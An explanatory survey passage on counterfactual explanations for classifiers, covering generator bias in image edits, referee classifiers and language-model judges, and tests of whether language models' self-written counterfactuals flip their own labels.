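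The method can turn a bowl of mashed potato into guacamole while leaving the bowl intact. It also exposed a shortcut that a classifier had learned from its dataset, according to an article on the website Machine Learning for Science. The training pictures for "bee" contained many flowers, and when the researchers asked for an edit towards "bee", the method added flowers but no bees.

### Masking and refilling words

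Text needs a different kind of search because words, unlike brightness values, cannot change by small amounts. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021) trained a language model to fill gaps in texts, given the surrounding text and a label such as "negative". To explain a classifier's decision on a film review, their method, MiCE, hides the words with the largest gradients, puts the opposite label in front of the text and uses the language model to fill the gaps in 15 different ways. It varies the share of hidden words between 0% and 55% to find a small share that is enough to flip the classifier's label. If no version flips it, MiCE continues editing from the three most promising versions, for up to three rounds.

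The input is a text and a desired label, and the output is a fluent text that usually gets that label. The label flipped for 100% of film reviews, with changes to about 17% to 19% of the words, and for 91.5% to 94.5% of multiple-choice reading questions. High rates are expected because the search continues until the label flips or its budget runs out, so they measure how well the search works, not whether the classifier understands reviews.

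In one enthusiastic review, MiCE changed only the rating at the end, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier, which had scored 95.9% on its test set, switched from positive to negative. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 very small edits to see whether this case was typical. When the target was "negative", the words that MiCE removed most disproportionately included "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". When it was "positive", they included "4/10". A rating is more relevant than a copyright mark, because it is evidence of what the reviewer thinks. But the edited review was still full of praise, and a classifier that understood it would not have switched to negative because of one number.

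Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of a MiCE edit might have been enough to flip the label, so a word can appear in an edit without having influenced the classifier. A tester can check for this by undoing the changes one at a time. MiCE is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per review.

### How much of the edit comes from the generator

When a generator trained on real pictures of tigers edits an image from "cheetah" to "tiger", it may add stripes because the classifier relies on them or because it normally draws tigers with them. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that it can be hard to separate the classifier's decision boundary from the generator's assumptions and from accidents of the search. Singla and colleagues also note that a generator trained on biased pictures passes on the bias. For example, if its training pictures showed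 smiles only on men, it might draw a man whenever it added a smile, regardless of which features the classifier used.

In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) tested this by applying the method of Augustin and colleagues to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so its gradients should not lead to meaningful edits. The random network never gave an edited picture the target label, yet five trained classifiers, which stood in for human judges, assigned between 14% and 23% of the pictures to the target class. Without the helper's gradient, these figures fell to between 0% and 4%, so the recognisable changes had come almost entirely from the helper.

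The helper also had a large effect with properly trained classifiers. With the helper, ConvNeXt, an ordinary image classifier with 87.8% accuracy, gave the target label to 95% of its edited pictures, and four other classifiers gave it to between 28% and 54%. Without the helper, ConvNeXt still gave the target label to 83%, but the other four gave it to only 1% to 20%. Much of what made the edits look like the target class therefore came from the helper, not from the classifier being explained.

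In this experiment the diffusion model added almost nothing recognisable by itself. It had learned from unlabelled pictures, and a random network gave it no useful direction. It could still add more with a trained classifier. If the classifier's gradient favours a little striped texture, the diffusion model might generate a whole tiger, even if the classifier would have labelled the texture alone as a tiger.

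Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every edit that doesn't change the tested classifier's label. This would remove all the pictures made for the random network, but the edits that pass would still include the helper's contribution.

The generator's contribution weakens favourable conclusions about a classifier more than unfavourable ones. If the classifier labels a picture "bee" when it contains only flowers, that is an error no matter which network drew the flowers. Faint noise in the edited picture may have caused the label, which a tester can check by submitting ordinary photographs of flowers. A convincing bee would be much weaker evidence that the classifier understands bees, because the generator or the helper could have supplied it. Similarly, MiCE's editor had learned from labelled reviews and may insert "awful" because negative reviews often contain that word. The review in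 which only the rating changed is stronger evidence, because the classifier's label flipped and nothing else in the text was different.

### Attempts to keep the generator out

Several newer methods limit what the generator can change. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to confine the edit to particular regions of the picture, which should reduce unrelated changes to the background. A diffusion model still draws the new content inside those regions. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* avoids a separate generator and builds the edit from evidence extracted from the classifier. It argues that a highly realistic picture can hide the evidence the classifier used. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) similarly criticizes methods that use an outside network to encode the picture, because that network may represent pictures differently from the classifier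 under test.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the diffusion model. Users switch named concepts on or off, and the model adjusts the relevant parts of the picture. This method doesn't need an additional classifier that works on noisy images, but its explanations concern the built-in classifier, so a hospital could not use them to test a different classifier it had already bought.

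The opposite choice is to leave the classifier out. He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, compare two sets of medical images, such as those of patients and healthy people, and separate what the sets share from what is particular to each. They make a counterfactual by swapping only the particular part. No classifier influences the result, so a classifier's shortcuts can neither distort it nor be revealed by it. One could still run a classifier on the edited images. But if a tag appeared mostly on the patients' images, the method might treat it as part of what distinguishes patients and change it along with the disease.

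A search can also use only real pictures. In *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations*, Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues use pictures that people have annotated with concepts such as "cat" or "sofa". They measure the distance between concepts on a family tree, where going from cat to dog takes two steps, by way of mammal, and going from cat to ant takes four. The program looks for a path from the original picture to a real picture with the desired label, preferring steps in which a small change in concepts goes with a large change in the classifier's output. It reports these changes as instructions, such as "replace the insect with a cat". Adding them up over many pictures shows which concepts the edits usually introduce or remove. In 2022 Filandrianos and colleagues reported that their explanations had revealed a bias in the training set that they had not known about. However,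 the method can describe only the annotated concepts, and two real photographs always differ in other ways, so a tester would still need a controlled edit to confirm what changed the classifier's output.

### When moving further undoes the change

A counterfactual describes only one point, even when no generator contributed to it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her that $14,000 would have been enough. The counterfactual doesn't guarantee that $16,000 would be enough too, that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, or that similar applicants would get similar advice, although she will probably assume all three.

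The boundary between two labels can be jagged. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest, a common type of classifier that combines many decision trees. An increase in working hours changes its decision, but a larger increase changes it back. The smaller increase is a correct counterfactual, but "more hours help" would be a false description of the learned rule. Similarly, changing 7/10 to 4/10 in the film review flipped the label, but only further edits could show whether 3/10, 2/10 and 1/10 would also flip it.

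Searches that minimise distance make this problem worse, because they tend to stop just past the boundary, where a slight further change is most likely to flip the label back. The series of pictures in progressive exaggeration doesn't show whether the label would hold if the change continued in the same direction. The generator draws each picture to raise the classifier's probability, so the series can change direction to avoid any region where going straight on would have lowered it.

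*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a single counterfactual provides some information about how a classifier behaves if the classifier is simple, such as a decision tree of limited depth. A counterfactual is also informative if the classifier's score cannot change faster than a known rate *L* and the explanation includes the counterfactual's score. In that case, if the score *f*(*x*′) is above the threshold *t*, every input within a distance of (*f*(*x*′) − *t*)/*L* from the counterfactual must get the same label. Suppose a bank's score can change by at most 0.05 for every $1,000 in the account, the threshold is 0.5 and the counterfactual scores 0.6. Then the decision will be the same for any balance within $2,000 of the counterfactual's. Without the score, the applicant could not calculate this margin.

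For complex classifiers, the explanation has to cover a region instead of a point. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if it comes with a region around it in which the label stays the same, or a region around the original input in which the same change always works, and uninformative if neither region exists. They propose that providers list these regions on an "explanation card". In their example, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, an applicant is advised to raise their savings to 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, any higher amount also works unless the applicant opens a checking account, and housing makes no difference. A tester learns more about the classifier's rule from these additions than from the original advice, including that opening a checking account might lead to a rejection.

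A decision tree's branches show where its regions begin and end, but there is no similarly direct way to find an image classifier's boundary. A tester can instead vary the edit, for instance by making a mark larger, smaller or fainter, and record how often the classifier still gives the new label. This gives statistical evidence about the variations sampled but doesn't guarantee that the label holds across the whole region.

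### Training for plausible counterfactuals

Most of these methods leave the classifier unchanged and look for better explanations of it. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) instead change the classifier so that a simple search finds sensible counterfactuals. They argue that a method designed to produce plausible explanations can do so even for a model that is highly vulnerable to adversarial examples. The same concern arose with diffusion methods and the random network.

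During training, their procedure repeatedly selects some examples, picks a different target label for each and runs a search like that of Wachter and colleagues. It compares the finished counterfactuals with real examples of the target class and penalises the model if they differ. It also saves unfinished edits from the search, treats them as adversarial examples and penalises the model when they fool it. These penalties are added to the usual penalty for wrong labels. In outline, the model minimises

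label error + *λ*₁ × (gap between counterfactuals and real examples) + *λ*₂ × (error on adversarial examples),

together with a smaller term that keeps the training stable. The numbers *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the weight of each penalty.

Altmeyer and colleagues report that this training made counterfactuals up to 90% less implausible and made the models more resistant to adversarial examples. Developers can also mark a feature such as age as one that applicants cannot change, and training makes the model relatively less sensitive to it. With such features marked, the change needed to reach a valid counterfactual was 19% smaller on average.

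This method helps testers because the search needs no generator, so a sensible edit reflects the classifier itself. But "plausible" here means similar to the training data, which may contain the shortcut. On the horse pictures, an edit that added both a horse and a copyright mark could count as plausible, because real pictures in the collection had both. Protecting the mark, as with age, might make the classifier less sensitive to it, but developers could do this only if they already knew the mark was there. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) also uses generated images against shortcuts, as counterexamples to the pattern a classifier has wrongly learned.

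## Deciding whether an edit changed the true answer

A search for counterfactuals yields an edited input and the label that the classifier gives it. To place the result in the table of four outcomes, a tester also needs the edited input's true label. Nobody has labelled it, because the search has only just created it. People can label a few dozen edits by hand, but a search can produce thousands. Testers can instead use a second classifier or a language model to label the edits, or use only edits made in a way that determines the true label.

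### A second classifier as referee

The simplest measure of a search method is the share of its edits that change the classifier's label. This measure ignores the true label, so it counts adversarial examples and edits that alter only a shortcut as successes. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) points out that altering only a shortcut also scores well on measures of similarity and size, because it barely changes the image.

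*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) shows that several common measures give better scores to tiny, adversarial-like changes. In one example, two methods edited a handwritten 7 so that a classifier would read it as a 9. The first result still looked like a 7 and the second like a 9, but the first scored about ten times better on a standard distance measure because fewer pixels had changed. A measure meant to capture interpretability gave an almost black picture a better score than a readable 8.

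They proposed two scores that use additional classifiers as referees. Tiny adversarial changes tend to work only on the model they were made for, so a separately trained referee should be harder to fool. The oracle score is the share of edits on which the classifier and the referee agree:

Oracle score = (1/|*C*|) Σ 1[*f*(*c*) = *o*(*c*)], summed over the edited inputs *c* in *C*

Here *C* is the set of edits that changed the classifier's label, and *f*(*c*) and *o*(*c*) are the labels that the classifier and the referee give *c*. The bracket is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. If the classifier labels 100 edited digits as 9s and the referee labels 73 of them as 9s, the score is 73%.

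The label variation score needs pictures with several labels each, such as faces labelled for make-up, lipstick and smiling. It uses a separate referee *o*ₗ for each label *l*:

LVSₗ = (1/|*X*|) Σ JS[*o*ₗ(*x*) ‖ *o*ₗ(*x*′)], summed over the original inputs *x* in *X*

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical. If an edit adds make-up to a face, the score should be high for make-up and close to 0 for smiling. It may also rise for lipstick, because lipstick is make-up. A high score for smiling would suggest that the classifier had wrongly linked smiles to make-up, but the score cannot detect a link to an unlabelled feature.

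Both scores depend on the referee. On handwritten digits, a search like Wachter and colleagues' got an oracle score of 73%. When Hvilshøj and colleagues trained a new referee on the same pictures with brightness on a different scale, the score for the same edits fell to 48%. On photographs of faces, this search scored 83%, only seven points below a method that made much more realistic edits. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarial change may also fool the referee, which could explain part of that 83%.

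Referees show a similar spread on medical images. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, edited chest X-rays to add or remove signs of effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Six public referees detected the intended change in between 32.0% and 47.2% of the same edits. The competing editing methods ranked in almost the same order under each referee, so the referees seem adequate for choosing a method. They are less useful for testing a classifier, because the tester has to know which individual edits changed the true label.

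Developers can also train an editing method to produce edits that referees accept. When Xing and colleagues trained one generator further against a set of classifiers, the six referees accepted between 63% and 77% of its edits, compared with at most 44% without this training. The rates may have risen because the images improved, or because the generator learned what classifiers in general respond to.

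### When the referee has learned the same shortcut

A referee trained on the same data as the classifier may have learned the same shortcut. If both rely only on the hospital's tag in the invented knee X-rays, they will agree on every picture whose tag a tester removes. The oracle score will then be 100%, even though all 475 new labels are wrong.

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warn about this in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) and suggest resampling the referee's training data to break the link. In the knee collection, the tester could draw the 25 untagged arthritic pictures and the 25 tagged healthy ones 19 times as often as the rest, which would make the tag equally common in both groups. This works only if the tester already knows about the tag and the collection contains every combination of tag and joint. Even then, the referee would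 be trained repeatedly on the same 50 pictures. Xing and colleagues dealt with a known shortcut differently. The direction from which an X-ray is taken correlates with disease, so they trained a separate effusion referee for each direction.

The shortcut is often unknown at first. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) studied a model that classified follicles, the structures that hold egg cells, in images of rat ovaries. Pathologists distinguish "growing" from "primordial" follicles by the layers of cells around the egg. The model was accurate on its test set, and heatmaps did not reveal what it was using. Counterfactuals showed that it was using size, because the search turned a primordial follicle into a growing one by making it bigger, without adding any cells.

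Growing follicles are usually bigger than primordial ones. In a later version of the data, described in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, 776 of the 1,507 follicles were small and primordial and 459 were large and growing, so a rule based on size alone would be right 82% of the time. A referee trained on these pictures might well classify an enlarged primordial follicle as growing.

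For their large experiments, Bender and colleagues used a referee trained on more representative data, in which the shortcut did not hold. They concede that this is unrealistic outside an experiment, because developers who had such data should train the classifier on it. For practical use, they propose that a human expert compare the original and the edit side by side and decide whether the relevant feature changed. This takes time, but the expert does not need to know machine learning or guess the shortcut in advance.

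### A language model as judge

For text, a tester can describe the task to a language model and ask it to label the edited input. The language model need not have been trained on the classifier's dataset, so it may not share the classifier's shortcuts. Language models judge ordinary text fairly well. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model matched human hate speech labels on 86.4% of an existing collection. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a language model that checked chatbot responses for rule violations agreed with people 86.7% of the time, while people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time.

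Edited text appears to be harder to judge. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used two methods to have five language models edit news items, film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each edit was meant to change the true label, which was the topic of the news item, the sentiment of the review, or whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Fifteen models then judged the results. Some were the same model that had produced the edits, or a related one. Others were independent, with or without extra training on the dataset.

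The researchers also recruited 90 native English speakers, who each labelled 15 edited texts. At least two people saw each text. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Independent judges without extra training came closest to the human results. They were the best match 2.17 times as often as they were the worst, compared with 0.54 times for independent judges with extra training. Yet the judges with extra training were generally the most accurate on unedited texts. On unedited news items, for example, BERT scored 95 out of 100 with extra training and Phi-4 scored 80 without it. On one set of 45 edited news items, people judged that the topic had changed in 80%, compared with 67% for Phi-4 and 31% for BERT. A tester should therefore check a judge on edited texts and not rely on its ordinary test score.

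Even the best judge models differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points in how often they found a changed label, sometimes finding more changes and sometimes fewer. When people and Phi-4 judged film reviews edited by the same model, people found a changed label in 62% of cases and Phi-4 in 93%. Wang and colleagues conclude that people still need to be involved.

The human labels also have problems, so the judges' errors don't explain the whole gap. The instructions told participants that they were simulating a model's behaviour from explanations, which may have led some to choose the label they thought the edit was aiming for. According to the human labels, 100% of the sentence-pair edits from every model and both methods changed the label. This seems too high, and Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords influenced the participants.

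One example shows why people might disagree about whether an edit changed the true answer. The original news item reports that pitcher Randy Johnson struck out 14 batters in 8 1/3 innings as the Arizona Diamondbacks beat the New York Mets 2-0 and ended a nine-game losing streak. A language model's edit was meant to change the topic from sports to business. In the edited version, Johnson struck out 14 "deals" in 8 1/3 "quarters", the losing streak was "in the stock market", and the National League became the "National Exchange".

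A reader who recognises Johnson and the teams may call this a garbled baseball report. Someone who does not follow baseball may notice the stock market and choose business. The judge model in the example first treated Johnson's name as a sign of sports, had trouble interpreting the mention of the stock market, and chose business. None of these answers is clearly wrong, because the text does not describe a possible event and the people who defined the topics presumably never decided how to classify nonsense. If a classifier answers "sports" here, that is poor evidence of whether it understands the task. It would be better to let annotators mark such texts as unclear, then leave those texts out of the test and report how many there were.

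The sample verdicts in a judge's prompt can also affect its decisions. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that was given a few such samples and then assessed answers to questions about videos. When most of the samples were acceptances, the judge accepted far more answers than people did, which raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark. An equal skew towards rejection had no such effect. Balancing the samples removed the inflation but did not make the judge reliable on individual answers.

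Unreliable individual verdicts can hide behind a correct total. Suppose a judge recognises a share *s* of the edits that changed the true label and correctly rejects a share *t* of those that did not. If the true label changed in a share *r* of all edits, the judge will report a change in

*sr* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *r*)

of them. With *s* = 0.8, *t* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.6, this comes to 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.6, which is exactly right, although the judge is wrong about 24 edits in every 100. *Truth or Twist?* compares totals, so a close match there does not guarantee agreement on each text. Labelling a random sample of edits by hand would let a tester estimate *s* and *t*, and with them correct the total. It would not show which of the remaining verdicts were wrong.

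### Edits with an answer known in advance

Sometimes a tester can edit an input and know its true label without a judge. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* for tasks whose inputs have two parts. One such task is natural language inference, the sentence-pair task from *Truth or Twist?*, in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither (neutral).

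Models can often guess the answer from the hypothesis alone. In one widely used dataset, MNLI, a model that never saw the premises reached 61.7% accuracy, against 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. Earlier researchers had found, for instance, that people who wrote contradictions for such datasets often used words like "no" and "sleeping". This proves that the data contain a shortcut, but a model that sees both sentences may not use it. The test has four steps:

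1. Run the model on the original pairs and keep those that it does not label "neutral".
2. Replace the premise of each pair with one drawn at random from another pair.
3. Assume that the two sentences are now unrelated, so that the true label is "neutral".
4. Count how often the model changes its label. Repeat with five random premises for each pair and average the results.

Replacing the premise "The other men shuffled" with "The dog barked" changes the true answer, because the hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around" follows from the first premise but not the second. A model that still answers "follows" after this edit has ignored the premise.

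The third step could fail, so Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped pairs by hand for each of ten datasets. The assumption held in 100% of cases for six datasets, 98% for two, 96% for one and 92% for one. By the 3/*n* rule, even 50 successes out of 50 are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. They dropped an eleventh dataset, SNLI, where the assumption held in only 70% of cases. Its sentences come from picture captions that often mention the same kinds of people. If the premise describes a man pointing at a chalkboard and the hypothesis describes a person walking over rough ground, annotators assume that both refer to the same person, so they label the pair a contradiction.

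The 92% was for questions about photographs, and the failures came mainly from swapping the photograph. In 4 of 25 such swaps, the true answer to a yes-or-no question was still "no". One model kept its answer after about 35% of photograph swaps, and some of those unchanged answers were probably correct.

Models changed their label after 97% to 100% of swaps on RTE, a small inference dataset, but after only 47% to 82% on MNLI. One model, T5-large, was 89.3% accurate on ordinary MNLI pairs but kept its label after 28.5% of swaps. A shortcut in the data did not always lead models to keep their answers. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, models could do well when given only part of the input, but those trained on the full input changed their answer after at least 97.6% of swaps.

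A model can become more accurate while paying less attention to the premise. GPT-3's accuracy on MNLI rose from 53.7% with no worked examples in its prompt to 77.4% with nine, but the share of swaps after which it changed its label fell from 92.9% to 62.0%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised parts of the dataset, which would help only with the original pairs.

A model can pass this test without understanding the task. Two random sentences rarely share many words, so a model that only checked for shared words would usually switch to "neutral". The test also omits pairs that the model originally called neutral. When the researchers added swapped pairs to T5-large's training data, the share of swaps that changed its label rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed the same. The model may have learned to read the premise, or only to notice when two sentences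 are about different things.

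## Asking a language model to write its own counterfactuals

A search algorithm has to run the classifier many times before it finds an edit that changes the label. When the classifier is a language model, a tester can instead ask it to write the edit. This takes one request and needs no gradients, so it also works with models that a company offers only over the internet. But whether the edit changes the label is still untested, as with the blood pressure of 110 in the heart disease example.

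### Three steps and a fresh conversation

The usual protocol has three steps:

1. The model labels an input.
2. The model rewrites the input so that its label would change.
3. In a fresh conversation, the model labels the rewritten input.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, illustrate this with Meta's 2023 language model Llama 2. They gave the model a candidate's CV and asked whether the candidate was a good fit for a senior software engineering job, and it answered no. They then asked it to change at most five words of the CV so that its answer would be yes, and it replaced a bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science. When they submitted the new CV in a fresh conversation, the model answered yes, so the counterfactual was correct. For this CV, changing the subject of the degree was enough to change the answer.

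The third step needs a fresh conversation because, if the request for a "yes" is still in the context, it may lead the model to answer yes regardless of the new CV. Suppose that 40% of a model's edits would flip its label in a fresh conversation, and that with the earlier exchange in the context, the model also gives the requested label for half of the other edits. The measured flip rate would then be 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%, although the edits are no better. The earlier exchange could also lower the rate if the model tends to repeat its first answer.

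Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured flip rates with and without the earlier exchange in view. The two rates often differed, so the model's label for an edited input depended partly on the conversation around it. Mayne and colleagues cite this work as their reason for always using a fresh conversation. Only the rate without the earlier exchange tests the explanation's claim that the edited input would by itself have received a different label.

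It matters less whether the first two steps share a conversation, because the model needs to know which label to move away from. They shared one in the CV example, but in the full experiments by Madsen and colleagues, each step had its own conversation, and the second request named the new label.

### Rewriting film reviews

Madsen and colleagues tested five models from 2023: two sizes of Llama 2, with 7 and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), two sizes of Falcon, with 7 and 40 billion, and the first version of Mistral, with 7 billion. The four tasks were to label film reviews as positive or negative, to answer two sets of multiple-choice questions about short texts, and to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

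Llama 2 and Mistral wrote counterfactuals that reliably flipped their labels only for film reviews, and Falcon did not do well on any task. Madsen and colleagues conclude that users should not trust self-explanations in general. They also note that a failure is less informative than a success, because a differently worded request might have worked, so they tried several wordings with the larger Llama 2. The wording made little difference except on the multiple-choice questions, where it mattered whether the request named the new answer.

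Some of these wordings asked for a text that "you" would classify as positive, and others for one that "a human" would. The flip rates were similar. This is consistent with Madsen and colleagues' suggestion that a model may not need self-knowledge to succeed. If it labels reviews much as people do, and writes reviews that people would call positive, its edits will flip the label it assigns.

One of their examples shows that a counterfactual can count as faithful without revealing which words produced the original label. The original review complained that a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly was awful, felt as if it was set in America and gave Kelly an Irish accent. Llama 2 labelled it negative. When asked to make it positive with as few edits as possible, the model wrote an almost entirely new review, which praised the film as thrilling and recommended it to anyone interested in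 Australian history. In a fresh conversation the model labelled the new review positive, so the counterfactual counted as faithful.

Another wording of the request gave a more useful edit, which changed "awful" to "amazing" and "worst" to "best". The model still made unnecessary changes, such as swapping Australians and Americans throughout. A tester would have to undo the changes one at a time to learn which mattered, as with the edits that MiCE finds.

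Madsen and colleagues used only inputs that the model had labelled correctly, because mislabelled inputs can produce false successes. If a model mistakes a positive review for a negative one and is then asked for a negative version, it can return the review unchanged, label it negative again, and appear to have written a faithful counterfactual. Leaving out mislabelled inputs keeps these false successes out of the flip rate, but it also removes the cases in which the model has already departed from the intended rule, which a tester looking for shortcuts would examine first. It would be better to keep these cases and ask for the opposite of the model's own label.

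### Salmonella and E. coli

*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compared an easy task with a harder one. The easy task was again judging the sentiment of film reviews, in 200 short extracts. For the harder task, the models read the titles of 200 official food recalls and chose among six categories, including biological, chemical and allergen hazards. The models were the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 1.1 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, all from 2024.

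On film reviews, the label changed after 39% of the smaller Gemma's edits, 95% of the larger Gemma's and 94% of Llama 3's. On food recalls, the figures were 11%, 41% and 29%. The rates were lower on food recalls even though that task had more labels, which might have made success easier because Randl and colleagues counted any change of label as a success.

The failures showed that all three models could find the important word, but they often did not replace it with one that pointed to a different kind of hazard. The Gemma models tended to put the word "salmonella" in bold type without replacing it. Llama 3 replaced it with another hazard of the same kind, such as E. coli. Both are bacteria, so the correct label for the edited title was still "biological", and Llama 3 was right not to change its answer. Such a case counts as a failure in the flip rate, even though the model labelled both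 titles correctly and only its rewriting was at fault.

The request may have contributed to this, because it asked for a version that would change the model's assessment but did not name the new label. The model therefore had to choose among five alternatives, where a task with two labels leaves only one. Randl and colleagues suggest that naming the new label could improve the results. The models were also bad at the food task itself, scoring between 0.30 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights all six hazards equally, compared with 0.89 to 0.95 on film reviews.

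Randl and colleagues returned to the problem in *Mind the Gap* (2025). They had the model write several edits at a high temperature, so that the edits would vary, and kept one that passed the check. They also gave a formula for estimating how many attempts this takes. *Mind the Gap* covers models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, a widely used way of computing feature attributions.

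Repeated attempts help because only one has to work. If each attempt works with probability *q*, independently of the others, at least one of *k* attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. Llama 3's flip rate on food recalls was 0.29, so nine independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one flip. In practice the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a model that replaces salmonella with E. coli once may well do something similar the next time.

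This makes the explanations more useful to someone asking about a particular decision, since every explanation that passes has been true of the model at least once. However, the method is now a search in which the language model proposes edits and the check rejects the bad ones. As with MiCE, the success rate therefore mainly measures how well the search works, not whether the model could predict what would change its label.

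### The jelly-bean problem

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues extended the test to six datasets and to seven models released in 2024 and early 2025. The models were a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, plus a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Most of the models had flip rates below 10% on one of the datasets, which consists of math word problems for schoolchildren.

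In the worked example, someone pours jelly beans into a box until it weighs 2 pounds, then adds enough brownies to triple the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and enough gummy worms to double the weight again. The question is how much the box weighs at the end. The weight goes from 2 to 6 to 8 and finally to 16 pounds.

The model had to rewrite the problem so that the answer would be 25. It raised the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3. The weight then goes from 3 to 9 to 11 to 22, so the correct answer to the new problem is 22. When the model solved its own problem in a fresh conversation, it answered 26.

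If the box starts at *w* pounds, the final weight is 2(3*w* + 2), or 6*w* + 4. This equals 25 only when *w* = 3.5, so no whole number would have worked. The model had to either start the box at 3.5 pounds or change something else in the problem.

The model made two separate mistakes here. Its edit missed the target by 3, and its solution to the edited problem was wrong by 4. Either mistake alone would have made it fail the test, but two mistakes can also cancel out. If the model had wrongly answered 25 in the fresh conversation, the test would have counted the counterfactual as a success, even though 25 is not the correct answer to the edited problem. That result would be right about the model's behaviour, because the counterfactual is only a claim that the model would answer 25.

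The low rates on mathematics are not comparable with the rates on film reviews. A review has only two possible labels, so any edit that changes the label produces the intended one, whereas an edit to a word problem has to produce one particular answer out of many. If Dehghanighobadi and colleagues had counted any change of answer as a success, the jelly-bean edit would have passed, because both 22 and 26 differ from 16. The low rates do show that a model can be good at solving word problems and still be bad at writing one with an answer chosen in advance.

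### How the flip rate grows with size

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, studied the effect of model size. They tested four Llama 3 models and six Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The study appeared in September 2026, but all ten models date from 2024. The models classified the sentiment of film reviews and judged whether a statement follows from a paragraph. Both tasks had two labels.

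Each model did both tasks under three versions of the second step. In the baseline version, the request gave the original label and asked for a minimal edit that would make "the classifier" choose the other one. In a second version, the first two steps shared a conversation. In a third, the model first listed the words that had caused its label and then changed only words from that list. In all three, the third step was separate. Averaged over these versions, the flip rates were:

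| Model | Film reviews | Does the statement follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 4% | 20% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 46% | 23% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 90% | 63% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 89% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 12% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 26% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 74% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 80% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 89% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 87% | 94% |

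The rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87, where 1 would mean that a larger model always had a higher rate. Kalyvas and colleagues fitted a line to the results, allowing for differences between tasks, model families and versions of the request. In that fit, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

The average gain of 12 points per doubling in model size was not spread evenly. At that rate, going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, slightly more than six doublings, would add about 73 points. Llama 3 gained 85 points on film reviews, but it gained them all by 8 billion parameters, and the next three doublings added nothing. Qwen 2.5 stopped improving at 32 billion on both tasks. Gains must level off eventually because a flip rate cannot exceed 100%, so the average would be a poor guide to the results of larger models.

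The lowest flip rates are also hard to interpret. A model will have a low flip rate if it labels nearly every review "positive", however well it edits, or if it does not follow the instruction to edit. A low flip rate alone therefore does not show that the model fails to understand what the label depends on.

### Do the edits fall on the evidence?

Kalyvas and colleagues wanted to know whether the models changed the parts of the text that people would consider relevant. Both datasets come with human annotations, in which people marked the words that justify the correct label. The researchers lined up each original text with its edited version and listed every word that the model had replaced, deleted or inserted. They then calculated

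ESMP = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

where *TP* is the number of changes inside the marked passages and *FP* is the number outside them. The name stands for evidence-supported modification precision. A score of 1 means that every change fell on marked evidence. The measure does not require the model to change all of the evidence, because that would reward larger edits.

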